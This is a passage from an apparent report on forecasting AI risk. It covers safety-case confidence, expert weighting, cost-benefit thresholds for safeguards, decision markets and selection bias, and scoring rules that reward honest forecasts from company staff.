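In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' estimates implied that 2025 AI models would reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI. These ranges left out some of the very high values, which lowered the average even where the simulated experts expected little real change. A company using simulated experts should therefore check whether a fall in estimated risk comes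 from their reasons or only from the shape of their ranges.

### Confidence in a safety case

Probabilities also appear in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case begins with a claim such as "this AI model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Barrett and colleagues developed their AI panel, which answered questions from Metaculus, to help put probabilities on such claims.

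They took a fragment of a published safety case about hacking, with seven parts that all had to hold. If the parts are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, a company would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in every part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They also added up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7 per cent come to 4.9 per cent, which gives almost the same answer. The methods differ more when confidence is lower. If the company were 90 per cent confident in each part, multiplying would give an overall confidence of 48 per cent, while adding the doubts would leave 30 per cent. The lower figure is safer to use when nobody knows how the parts are related.

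A full safety case has many more than seven parts, so reaching high confidence this way may be impossible. A company can be more confident if it has separate arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. The benefit is smaller if both arguments rely on the same tests.

One claim in the fragment is that the company will take its AI model offline within a day of discovering it is no longer safe. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is a forecast of what the company's own executives will do when a shutdown would cost a lot of money. A successful drill is only weak evidence that they would do it, because nothing is at stake in one.

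The AI panel gave a 67 per cent chance to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut systems down. That isn't the chance that executives would refuse a shutdown, since people sometimes act against their incentives. To estimate that, the company would need to ask a more specific question, such as "If the security team reports a new kind of attack that uses our model, will the model be offline 24 hours later?" The panel also gave between 62 and 73 per cent to six other, quite different objections, which suggests it didn't distinguish between them well.

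People who write a safety case for their own employer's product usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing others, some from outside the company, to look for flaws in it. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

Confidence in a safety case is different from the probability of harm. If a company is 95 per cent confident in its safety case, the remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the argument doesn't support its claim, and even then the model might be harmless. A company can often be more confident in a modest numerical claim, such as "the chance of damage above $1 billion is at most 2 per cent", than in a claim that there is no risk at all. A risk model can supply the evidence for such a numerical claim.

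### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight, including the one who seems to have overlooked the starting figure. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have proved accurate. Experts first answer a set of test questions, often ten or more, to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time.

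The organisers then calculate two scores for each expert. The calibration score measures how likely the expert's hits and misses would be if their ranges were as reliable as they claimed. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

Suppose two experts each give 90 per cent ranges for ten questions. The truth falls outside the first expert's ranges once, the expected number, and outside the second's six times. If the second expert's ranges were really 90 per cent reliable, six or more misses would happen only about once in 7,000 such tests, so that expert would get almost no weight, however narrow the ranges were.

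Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They used 80 per cent of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the combined estimates. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies, on a score that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. If the methods were equally good, a result that strong would occur about once in a thousand times.

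The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weighting was better calibrated on the questions held back for checking, so a safety committee mainly worried about overconfidence might prefer equal weights, or want to see both results.

An AI developer could base its test questions for experts on its own unpublished test results and on unpublished figures on recent cybercrime. Nobody has shown that experts who do well on such questions are better at predicting how much harm a new AI model would cause. With nine experts, the method could also let one or two people determine the result, so the developer should keep every expert's reasons, even when it ignores their estimates.

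### The objection to precise numbers

Critics object that an estimate for something that has never happened looks more exact than it is. An executive who reads "$103 million" may forget that the range went up to $1.75 billion. Even that range covers only the uncertainty the experts were asked about. It leaves out new kinds of attack, which this method can't handle well because multiplying zero current attackers by any amount still gives zero. Experts may also overlook rare disasters when they estimate average damage. If 99 attacks cost $0.5 million each and one costs $500 million, the average is about $5.5 million, eleven times the typical cost.

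Gekker and colleagues prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds, provided the thresholds are easy to resolve. They would rather argue about danger while setting a threshold than when a release is waiting.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, reply that leaving out the numbers makes a judgement harder to check but no more certain. Almost any outcome could fit a company's prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if the company predicts a tenfold increase and losses barely change, it knows it has to review its estimates. Numbers also show where people disagree, as they did in the malware pilot. Whoever sets a capability threshold still has to decide how much danger is acceptable, even if they don't write down an estimate.

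This is a good reason to make the estimates, but a weaker reason to base a decision on the exact result. Murray and colleagues advise against using their cyber figures that way, and suggest using them to compare risks and decide which to work on first. They point to aviation, where regulators require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But aircraft engineers can test parts thousands of times, and they don't face criminals who adapt to get around safety measures.

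A company could instead use the broad bands that some other researchers have proposed, such as "between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year". Bands make the uncertainty harder to overlook, although two estimates on either side of a boundary can look more different than they are. The company could also show decision-makers the whole range and the estimate that contributes most to it.

The reply works better if someone can check the numbers later. A company can compare a ransomware estimate with losses the following year. For an engineered epidemic, it can usually check only the earlier steps, such as whether novices with the AI model can complete the laboratory work.

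## From a probability to a decision

A reader of Anthropic's Claude 3 estimates asked what probability of crossing a warning line should count as crossing it. The Anthropic employee who replied did not name a number. A company can calculate this threshold if it can estimate what a safeguard costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a model causes a serious incident if the company releases it without a certain safeguard. H is the harm the incident would do, r is the share of the expected harm that the safeguard would prevent, and C is the cost of the safeguard, including any delay. Without the safeguard, the expected harm is p × H. With it, the company pays C and still faces an expected harm of (1 − r) × p × H. Adding the safeguard is the better choice when:

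p × r × H > C

If the safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent half the expected harm from a $10 billion incident, the company should add it when p is above:

$50 million ÷ (0.5 × $10 billion) = 1 per cent

For a safeguard that costs $250 million, the threshold is 5 per cent.

These are probabilities of an incident, but the reader had asked about crossing a line, which a model can do without anyone using it to do harm. If a model that crosses the line has a 5 per cent chance of causing the incident, and one that doesn't cross has none, then a 1 per cent chance of an incident corresponds to a 20 per cent chance of crossing. If a model that crosses has only a 2 per cent chance of causing the incident, the company should wait for a 50 per cent chance of crossing. Whether an estimate of 30 per cent, such as Anthropic's, justifies the safeguard therefore depends on how the company thinks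 the harm would come about.

With thresholds this low, the formula for combining forecasts can change the decision. If half the forecasters put p at 0.1 per cent and half at 3 per cent, the simple average is 1.55 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds is about 0.55 per cent. Only the simple average is above the 1 per cent threshold. The simple average is the right figure if the company thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, because the expected harm is then midway between their estimates. The company should choose the formula before it sees the forecasts.

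### What the rule leaves out

Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. If lawsuits and lost customers cost the company $200 million of the $10 billion, and it counts only that, the threshold rises from 1 to 50 per cent. H therefore has to include everyone's losses. C should likewise include the losses of users who have to wait, such as security teams that would have used the model to find flaws in their own systems.

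The rule also treats both choices as final. A company that delays for a month can still release the model afterwards, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. If better evidence will arrive soon, waiting is worth more than the formula implies, so the threshold should be lower for an irreversible release.

By the same arithmetic, a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion loss is no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would pay more than that to avoid the risk, especially if the disaster would kill people, and no dollar figure makes sense for human extinction. Raising H to $1 trillion lowers the threshold to 0.01 per cent, and no one's forecasting record shows whether they can estimate probabilities that low.

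Small risks also add up across releases. If a company releases ten models, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of causing the incident, the chance that at least one of them does is 8.6 per cent, yet the rule wouldn't call for the $50 million safeguard on any of them. A board could reasonably want to limit the total risk for the year as well.

### Decision markets

To choose between options, a company needs a conditional forecast for each one, such as the probability of an incident if it releases the model now and the probability if it adds the safeguard first. It can get these forecasts from a decision market, which is a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each option. The company uses the prices to choose an option, then cancels the markets on the others and refunds the traders. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson traces the idea of getting conditional forecasts from markets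 to an article he published in 1999. He calls the use of decision markets in government "futarchy".

Hanson's *Conditional Markets* gives the example of a government considering moving troops. Traders can buy one contract that pays $1 if the troops move and a war follows, and another that pays $1 if the troops move. If the first costs 6 cents and the second costs 30 cents, the implied chance of war if the troops move is 6 ÷ 30, or 20 per cent. The government can compare that with the chance of war if the troops stay.

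An AI company could run the same kind of market on serious incidents, but the price might mislead it. This invented example covers 1,000 models, of which 20 per cent are risky. The company's tests are good but imperfect, so it releases 10 per cent of the risky models and 90 per cent of the safe ones:

| | Risky models | Safe models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an incident if released | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |
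| Number released | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Expected incidents among those released | 6 | 14.4 | 20.4 |

Incidents follow 20.4 of the 740 releases, or about 2.8 per cent. Traders who haven't seen a model's test results but know how the company behaves will therefore forecast a 2.8 per cent chance of an incident after release. This is a good forecast for the models the company chooses to release. But if the company released all 1,000 models, the rate would be 7.6 per cent overall and 21 per cent among the 260 it had held back.

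The threshold for the $250 million safeguard is 5 per cent. A committee that relied on the price would leave the safeguard out, although the average model needs it. The price was low only because the company was screening its models, so if the company took the low price as a reason to stop screening, the risk would nearly triple.

### Does it help if the market decides?

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999. It arises when someone learns something after traders have set a price, and that information affects the decision. A common cause can create the same problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which a US election result and a nuclear attack both depend on whether Kim Jong-un is still in power, so the market price links the two even though the election doesn't affect the risk of an attack.

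Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that the bias remains even if the organisation commits to following the prices. In the example, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that either always lands heads (59 per cent likely) or always lands tails (41 per cent likely). Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the other market. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If others find out that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If they find out that it always lands tails, its price will fall and everyone will get their money back.

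*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how a trader named Bolton Bailey tried this on Manifold. He arranged for traders to learn the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Until then, they priced B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the time the market closed.

Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased but thinks this can be avoided. He would let people with inside information trade, announce shortly beforehand when the decision will be made, and include "wait" as an option with its own market. An AI company could open its market after the last test results arrive, admit only staff who have seen them, and close it just before the committee meets. The traders would then know most of what the committee knows. However, the market would be small, and its forecast would come too late to start building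 a safeguard that takes months.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that traders can create the bias themselves. In its example, a country uses a market to decide whether to build a huge bronze bull that would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that a project this wasteful would be approved only when the economy is strong, they will expect a stronger economy if the bull is approved, and their bets will get it built. Staff at an AI company might similarly assume that their colleagues would back an unprotected release only after seeing reassuring evidence.

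Nobody knows how often this would happen. Hanson thinks serious selection bias is rare, while the post describes it as the normal result. The post's only evidence from a company is the overpricing in Ford's market in new car features. Traders may have reasoned that any feature Ford bothered to test must have some merit, but the post calls this evidence circumstantial, and ordinary optimism would explain the overpricing equally well.

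One of Dynomight's readers offered a more limited defence, arguing that these markets may pick the best option even if they misprice the others. The bias is greatest for options that will probably not be chosen, because people who bet on them almost always get their money back. Someone whose own bid could tip the decision has to take a possible loss seriously. This would not be enough for an AI company, which also needs an accurate price for releasing a model without a safeguard, usually an unlikely option, to work out how much the safeguard helps.

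A prediction poll has a similar weakness. The company can ask the right question, which is how likely an incident would be if it released the model regardless of the remaining test results. But it can score the answers only for models it releases.

Dynomight recommends treating conditional prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically.

### Why a forecaster might lie

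Selection bias can mislead a company even when everyone is honest, but a decision market can also reward dishonesty. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader who doesn't care about the decision itself can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. Current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both beliefs truthfully, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses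 solar and rewards her for correcting the solar forecast. Her expected reward under a common scoring rule is 2/9 of a point, and the company has made the investment she thinks is worse.

An engineer forecasting two safeguards could do the same by understating how well the better one would work, so that the company picks the one for which he has corrected his colleagues' forecasts.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this if the company always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, extended the result. Honesty is the best policy only if every option always has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The company then has to divide each forecaster's score by the chance that the chosen option had:

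adjusted score = ordinary score ÷ chance of the chosen option

If an option has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen, the forecaster's score for it is multiplied by 50 when it is chosen. The forecaster therefore expects 0.02 × 50 = 1 times the ordinary score, the same as for any other option, and gains nothing by steering the decision. This holds for someone who forecasts once and has no other interest in what the company chooses.

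In the earlier market-maker example, dividing payouts by a 1 per cent chance would raise the sponsor's largest possible loss from $69.3 to $6,930. That loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

### Deciding some cases at random

Randomness can also correct the selection bias. In the example of 1,000 models, the company could decide a randomly chosen 5 per cent of cases by tossing a coin. A model it wanted to hold back would then have a 2.5 per cent chance of release, and one it wanted to release would have a 97.5 per cent chance.

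The coin tosses alone would barely change the price, because incidents would follow 2.9 per cent of releases instead of 2.8. This is why *Futarchy is parasitic* calls a random share of this size mostly ineffective. The company also has to reweight the results, counting each model it released against its own judgement 40 times (1 ÷ 0.025) and every other released model about 1.03 times. The weighted incident rate is then 7.6 per cent, which is the correct rate for a policy of releasing every model.

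Alternatively, the company could settle bets only on the cases decided by coin toss and refund the rest. But *Futarchy is parasitic* points out that anyone who wanted a particular decision could then push up the price at little risk, because the company would usually return the money.

No AI company could defend random releases of dangerous models. In the example, the company would release six or seven models that it had judged too risky, and more than one in five of those would cause an incident. The people harmed would not have agreed to take part in an experiment to improve the company's forecasts. The company would also break its own safety framework if it released a model without the required safeguards.

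Making the random share very small wouldn't solve the problem. A company that had four major releases a year and decided 1 per cent of them at random would average one random decision every 25 years, which is too few to learn from. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that the method also works only if forecasters believe every option has a real chance. Staff would have good reason to doubt that executives would release a dangerous model on a coin toss. Chen and colleagues say that even hiring a slower software developer for the sake of better forecasts is "simply not credible behavior".

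### Randomising only towards caution

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less disruptive version in which the organisation randomly rejects about 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have made, but never makes a change it would have rejected. An AI company could randomly choose 5 per cent of its approved releases and delay them by a month, or limit them to a small group of customers at first.

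This would expose nobody to a model the company considered too dangerous, and it would show whether delay or narrower access reduces incidents among approved models. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would have to count only the randomly rejected cases. It would, because most models a company holds back are ones it already considered risky, and including them would bring back the selection bias.

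Caution-only randomising can't show what would happen if the company released the models it normally holds back. In the example, those are the 260 models with a 21 per cent incident rate. This kind of randomising also fails Chen and colleagues' condition, since an unsafe release would have no chance of being chosen, so a forecaster could still gain by lying.

Random delays would also produce few cases, since delaying 5 per cent of releases at four releases a year means one delay every five years on average. The company would learn much faster by randomising among customers. For example, it could give a stricter misuse filter to 10 per cent of accounts and compare how often people in each group get forbidden help. The other accounts would keep the protection the company had already judged adequate. Such a trial could resolve forecasts about the filter within weeks, but it would reveal little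 about rare attackers who cause enormous damage.

Chen and colleagues also found a method that needs no randomness. The company asks a single expert to recommend an option and pays according to how well the choice turns out, so the expert profits from giving the best advice. This works well for decisions whose results soon become clear, but badly for catastrophic risk, because a reckless recommendation will usually turn out well. The company would also hear from only one person.

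### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can change the event it is about. Researchers call such forecasts "performative", and *Carroll Mechanisms* mentions voters who respond to election predictions. In safety work, a high estimate of risk often turns out wrong because it leads the company to add a safeguard.

A company might add a misuse filter whenever staff put the chance of an incident above 10 per cent. If the true chance is 20 per cent without the filter and 4 per cent with it, no forecast can be correct. A forecast above 10 per cent leads the company to add the filter, which lowers the chance to 4 per cent, while a forecast of 10 per cent or less leaves the chance at 20 per cent.

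The company could strengthen the filter as the forecast rises, reaching full strength at 20 per cent. If the chance of an incident fell in proportion to the filter's strength, a forecast of about 11 per cent would match the chance that remained once the company had set the filter in response to it. But that number would depend on the company's policy as much as on the danger of the model.

Scoring makes the problem worse. If the company adds the filter and no incident follows, the engineer who said 20 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.04, and a colleague who said 4 per cent gets 0.0016. The engineer's warning may have prevented the incident, yet the colleague looks more accurate. After a few rounds, staff will learn to forecast how the company will react instead of how dangerous the model is.

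Asking separately about each option, with and without the filter, removes the contradiction. But the company will observe only one of the outcomes, so the selection problem returns. It is better to have staff forecast something the company can still measure after it adds the filter. For example, they could predict how many of 20 hired testers will get dangerous help from the unfiltered model in a closed setting. The company can run that test whether or not it plans to release the model with a filter, and the result will show whether the warning was justified.

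### Advice, a trigger or a binding rule

A forecast can be advice that the committee weighs with other evidence before deciding. Anthropic used its Claude 3 estimates in roughly this way. Treating the forecast as advice lets the committee use evidence that arrived later and discount a probability that looks wrong. But the committee's extra knowledge also biases conditional forecasts, and the committee can ignore the forecast completely. Requiring it to record why it departed from the forecast would at least let colleagues check its reasons later.

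A company could instead use a forecast to trigger more testing. In the earlier example, a pass on a test raised the chance that a model was dangerous from 10 to 23 per cent. If a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of causing the $10 billion incident, the company should add the $50 million safeguard when the chance of danger is above 20 per cent, so it would add it only after a pass. Averaged over both results, the test is worth:

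0.35 × (0.0114 × 0.5 × $10 billion − $50 million) ≈ $2.5 million

Here 0.35 is the chance of a pass, and 0.0114 is the chance of an incident after a pass. The company should run the test if it costs less than $2.5 million, including the cost of any delay.

By the same calculation, this test can change the decision only if the chance of danger beforehand is between about 9 and 47 per cent. Below that range even a pass won't raise the chance to 20 per cent, and above it even a fail won't bring it below 20. The trigger for testing should therefore be well below the 20 per cent at which the company adds the safeguard, and above 47 per cent the company should add the safeguard without waiting for this test.

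A trigger also makes randomisation acceptable, because the company can randomise tests instead of releases. Staff would forecast the test result. The company would run the test whenever the forecast was high enough, and also in a random 10 per cent of the other cases. It would multiply the scores from those random tests by ten. Forecasters could then expect the same score as if the company always ran the test, so they would gain nothing by choosing a number just to cause or avoid one. The company would occasionally run an unnecessary test, but that harms nobody.

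Under a binding rule, a forecast above a set level automatically delays the release or requires a safeguard. Executives can't ignore the forecast. If the decision depends only on the forecast, private information that the committee learns later can't bias the conditional forecasts, but the company can't use that information either. If the set level were 1 per cent, a forecast of 1.1 per cent would stop a release that a forecast of 0.9 per cent would allow, though no panel can tell such probabilities apart. A binding rule also gives staff more reason to distort their forecasts, as the Anthropic employee warned.

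If a company wants a binding rule, the rule should only allow forecasts to make the company more cautious. A high forecast could delay a release until a named officer overrules it in writing, but a low one would never excuse the company from a test or safeguard that its framework already requires. The company might then lose time and money when a forecast is too high, but it would keep its existing protections even when a forecast is too low.

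## How to reward staff for accurate forecasts

Forecasting takes staff away from other work, and an honest forecast may annoy their colleagues. A company therefore has to give people a reason to put in the effort and to report what they believe. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. Two examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic rule that Hanson used as the basis for his market maker.

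### What honesty pays

Suppose a company pays $500 × (1 − Brier score) for each question, and an engineer thinks a model has a 30 per cent chance of passing a test. If she reports a probability of q, her average Brier score will be:

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

She can't change the 0.21, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is zero only if she reports 30 per cent. If she reports 10 per cent, she loses 0.04 of the maximum reward on average, or $20.

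| She reports | Average payment | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $395 | $0 |
| 25% | $393.75 | $1.25 |
| 20% | $390 | $5 |
| 10% | $375 | $20 |
| 0% | $350 | $45 |

This penalty is weak because she can cut her forecast by two-thirds and lose only about 5 per cent of her payment. If a low number would spare her an argument with the product team, she may think that is worth losing $20.

The reward for effort is just as weak. If an afternoon with the test logs were equally likely to move her estimate to 20 or 40 per cent, spending it that way would raise her average payment by $5. For rare events the incentive almost disappears, since someone who believes 1 per cent and reports zero loses only 5 cents on average. The penalty is much larger under the logarithmic rule, because a forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens. A company that used this rule would have to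 limit how close forecasts could be to 0 or 100 per cent.

Much of the $500 also rewards no skill, since anyone can earn $375 by always answering 50 per cent. The company could instead subtract the average of colleagues' scores from each person's score, and pay the result multiplied by a larger sum. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that subtracting other people's scores leaves the incentive for honesty intact. Under this scheme, some payments would be negative. If the company replaced those with zero, staff could gamble without risk, so it would have to give everyone a fixed sum at the start and deduct any losses from it.

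Proper scoring also relies on people caring only about their average payment. If the engineer honestly reports a 30 per cent chance that the model will pass, she gets $455 if it fails and $255 if it passes. If she reports 40 per cent instead, she gets $420 or $320, which lowers her average payment by $5 but halves the gap between the two outcomes. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer that. The company can remove this incentive to misreport by using the score to set her chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a Brier score of 0.09 gives her a 91 per cent chance of $500.

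A lottery that rewards accurate forecasts works in theory, but people often misunderstand it. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) found that when participants were given exact information about such a lottery, error rates exceeded 40 per cent and only 15 per cent of people consistently told the truth. The false reports were too cautious. People were most honest when the researchers withheld the numbers. A company should probably just tell staff that they will do best by answering honestly, and show the formula to anyone who asks.

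### Cash, play money and prestige

Even a small cash prize can improve forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten figures for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They offered $100 each to the five most accurate people in one group and to five people drawn at random from another. The accuracy prizes averaged little more than a dollar per person. People competing for them typically spent 41 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the random-draw group, and their errors were about a fifth of a standard deviation smaller.

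The 17 superforecasters in the study did much better than either group and typically spent two and a quarter hours on the same questions. They also got a higher fee, $25 instead of $5, but their skill and interest in forecasting probably explain more of the difference. For a company, finding people who like forecasting may matter more than increasing the prize.

Play money is easier for a company to use than real money, and it may be enough to get accurate forecasts. Schwarz writes that early research found most markets relatively accurate with either kind. But the markets differed in their traders and questions, so this doesn't show that money makes no difference. The two kinds also overlap. Yagudin and colleagues note that in the early real-money markets at Hewlett-Packard and Siemens, the companies gave traders a starting portfolio or matched their deposits, so staff were partly betting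 their employer's money. Play money can have real value if traders can win prizes with it.

Rewarding staff with prestige costs even less. Schwarz thought staff valued a place on the leaderboard of Google's first market more than its cash prizes, and Koch's traders were active without any prizes. The Good Judgment Project gave its best forecasters the title "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference.

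Working time may be the most useful reward, since forecasters who have no time to read the evidence can't respond to any other incentive. It is also hard to get, as none of Schwarz's three managers let him spend a day a week on Google's second market, although company policy allowed it. An AI company could avoid this problem by making forecasting part of the evaluation team's normal duties and giving other participants an agreed number of hours for it.

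### Contests with one winner

Leaderboards and prizes for the most accurate forecaster can undo the incentive for honest reporting that a proper scoring rule creates. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two people. One thinks an event has an 80 per cent chance and expects her rival to say 90. If she reports 80, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 per cent chance. If she reports 95, she wins if it does happen, which raises her chance of the prize to 80 per cent. The company then receives forecasts of 90 and 95, both higher than the 80 she believes.

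Good forecasters notice this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then chosen the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five.

Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found both problems in Metaculus tournaments. At an AI company, an engineer who spotted a fault in a test might keep it to herself until the contest closed, even though the safety team needed to know immediately.

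A company can restore honesty by choosing the winner in a lottery where better scores give better chances. For two people, Witkowski and colleagues' method amounts to:

chance of winning = (1 + own score − rival's score) ÷ 2

Each score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80 per cent now has a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if she reports 80 per cent, and a 49.4 per cent chance if she reports 95 per cent. Honest reporting is again her best strategy, but by only 1.1 percentage points. With 100 forecasters, the same method never gives anyone more than a 2 per cent chance of winning on a single question, however accurate they are.

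The company holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win. The proof that people will report their forecasts honestly assumes that news about one question wouldn't change their forecasts on the others. AI tests don't meet this condition, since the same improvement in a model often raises its scores on many of them.

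The distortion may do less harm to a group's combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts, because simple averages are usually not extreme enough and the exaggeration offset this. But a company can extremise honest forecasts itself, by an amount it chooses, whereas it can't tell how much staff have exaggerated.

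One large prize suits public competitions because it attracts attention and avoids many small payments. A company already pays its staff every month, so it can pay everyone according to their forecasting score.

### Questions that resolve late or never

These rewards can't be calculated until the outcome is known, which may take years for the most important safety questions. Forecasts of catastrophes have an additional problem. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee who forecasts the risk that her firm will go bankrupt. A bankrupt firm won't pay her bonus, so she cares about her score only if the firm survives, and in that case a forecast of zero risk scores best. An employee has the same incentive when forecasting whether her company's model will cause a disaster large enough to destroy the company.

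Some questions are expensive to resolve. A company might have ten questions about what a month of extra elicitation would add to a model's score, but only enough money to investigate one. It can collect forecasts on all ten, then pick one at random to investigate. Staff still do best by giving honest forecasts on all ten, since any of them might be picked.

When the company can't check the answer to a long-term question, it can reward people for their accuracy on a related question that it can check. In a method called choice-matching, each person answers both the long-term question and a short-term one whose answer the company will learn. Part of the reward depends on the person's own accuracy on the short-term question, and part on the short-term accuracy of everyone who gave the same long-term answer. For example, staff might say whether AI will help cause a major epidemic by 2040, and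 forecast how many novices will complete a laboratory task next year. Someone who expects the epidemic should expect others who agree with her to make better laboratory forecasts, so she gains by giving her true long-term answer.

Her reasoning depends on people believing that the two questions are linked. Researchers in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to reforestation, but only 54 per cent of people thought the answers would rise together, and a quarter thought the opposite. Even if staff agree that two questions are linked, they can be wrong. A company might reward its laboratory forecasters for years and learn nothing about epidemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-term questions but disagreed widely about the risk of extinction.

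Alternatively, a panel of experts can settle the question. The company appoints them in advance, shows them the evidence after a year, and asks whether, say, its model contributed seriously to a particular attack. Staff then forecast the panel's verdict, so they also learn to predict its mistakes. Before the Active Site trial, the median virologist expected 40 per cent of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, but about 5 per cent did. If virologists had settled the question without a trial, an employee who forecast 40 per cent would have received a perfect score.

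### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring lets a company reward forecasters without knowing the outcome. The company divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and look for the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues tested this in the trial with the $100 prizes. A third group tried to predict superforecasters' answers rather than the outcomes. Its median forecasts were about as accurate as those of the group scored on outcomes, and its members spent slightly longer on them. The group scored on outcomes did somewhat better on a second measure, which also counted how well people expressed their uncertainty.

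This is encouraging, but the participants were ordinary people predicting the answers of a panel they had reason to trust. Lehmann points out that they may have behaved differently when predicting people like themselves. A company could stay closer to what worked in the trial by asking staff to predict the answers of an outside panel of superforecasters rather than one another's.

Forecasters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 under 13 possible policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. No one can check most of those forecasts, but the forecasters also predicted how many people would die without any new policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths,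 but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Reciprocal scoring can also make people withhold what only they know. Suppose an engineer has seen a model do something alarming, and each person in the other group has an independent 10 per cent chance of having noticed it too. If that group has 50 people, the chance that nobody noticed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so she should use the information in her forecast. If it has ten people, the chance is 35 per cent. Even if one or two of them noticed, that may not be enough to move the group's median, which is what she is predicting. A small company that used reciprocal scoring would therefore discourage staff from revealing the private knowledge it most wants to hear.

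Seven of the 19 forecasters who later answered a survey admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though they estimated the average difference at only about 15 per cent.

A simpler version scores each person against the average of everyone's forecasts. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) points out that the company can do this immediately, without waiting to see what happens. Lehmann describes a study of low-probability events in which this method made forecasts significantly more accurate than no incentive did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did, so it is one of the more promising options for severe harms. But if everyone else underestimates a risk, the person who estimates it correctly gets the worst score.

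Peer prediction rewards people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. Suppose two reviewers read the same logs and each reports whether the model looks dangerous. If it is dangerous, both are more likely to say so. The company can therefore use the first reviewer's answer to calculate how likely the second is to report danger, and pay the first according to how accurate that prediction was. This requires knowing how common dangerous models are and how reviewers react to the evidence. In a variant called the Bayesian truth serum, reviewers also predict their colleagues' answers, so the company doesn't need to know this in advance.

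In both versions, the reviewers can earn at least as much by all saying "safe". Lehmann cites an experiment in which people who played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, while a group that received a fixed payment was more honest. The game was unusually easy to exploit and honesty took no effort, but colleagues who review every new model together would have plenty of time to learn to coordinate in the same way.

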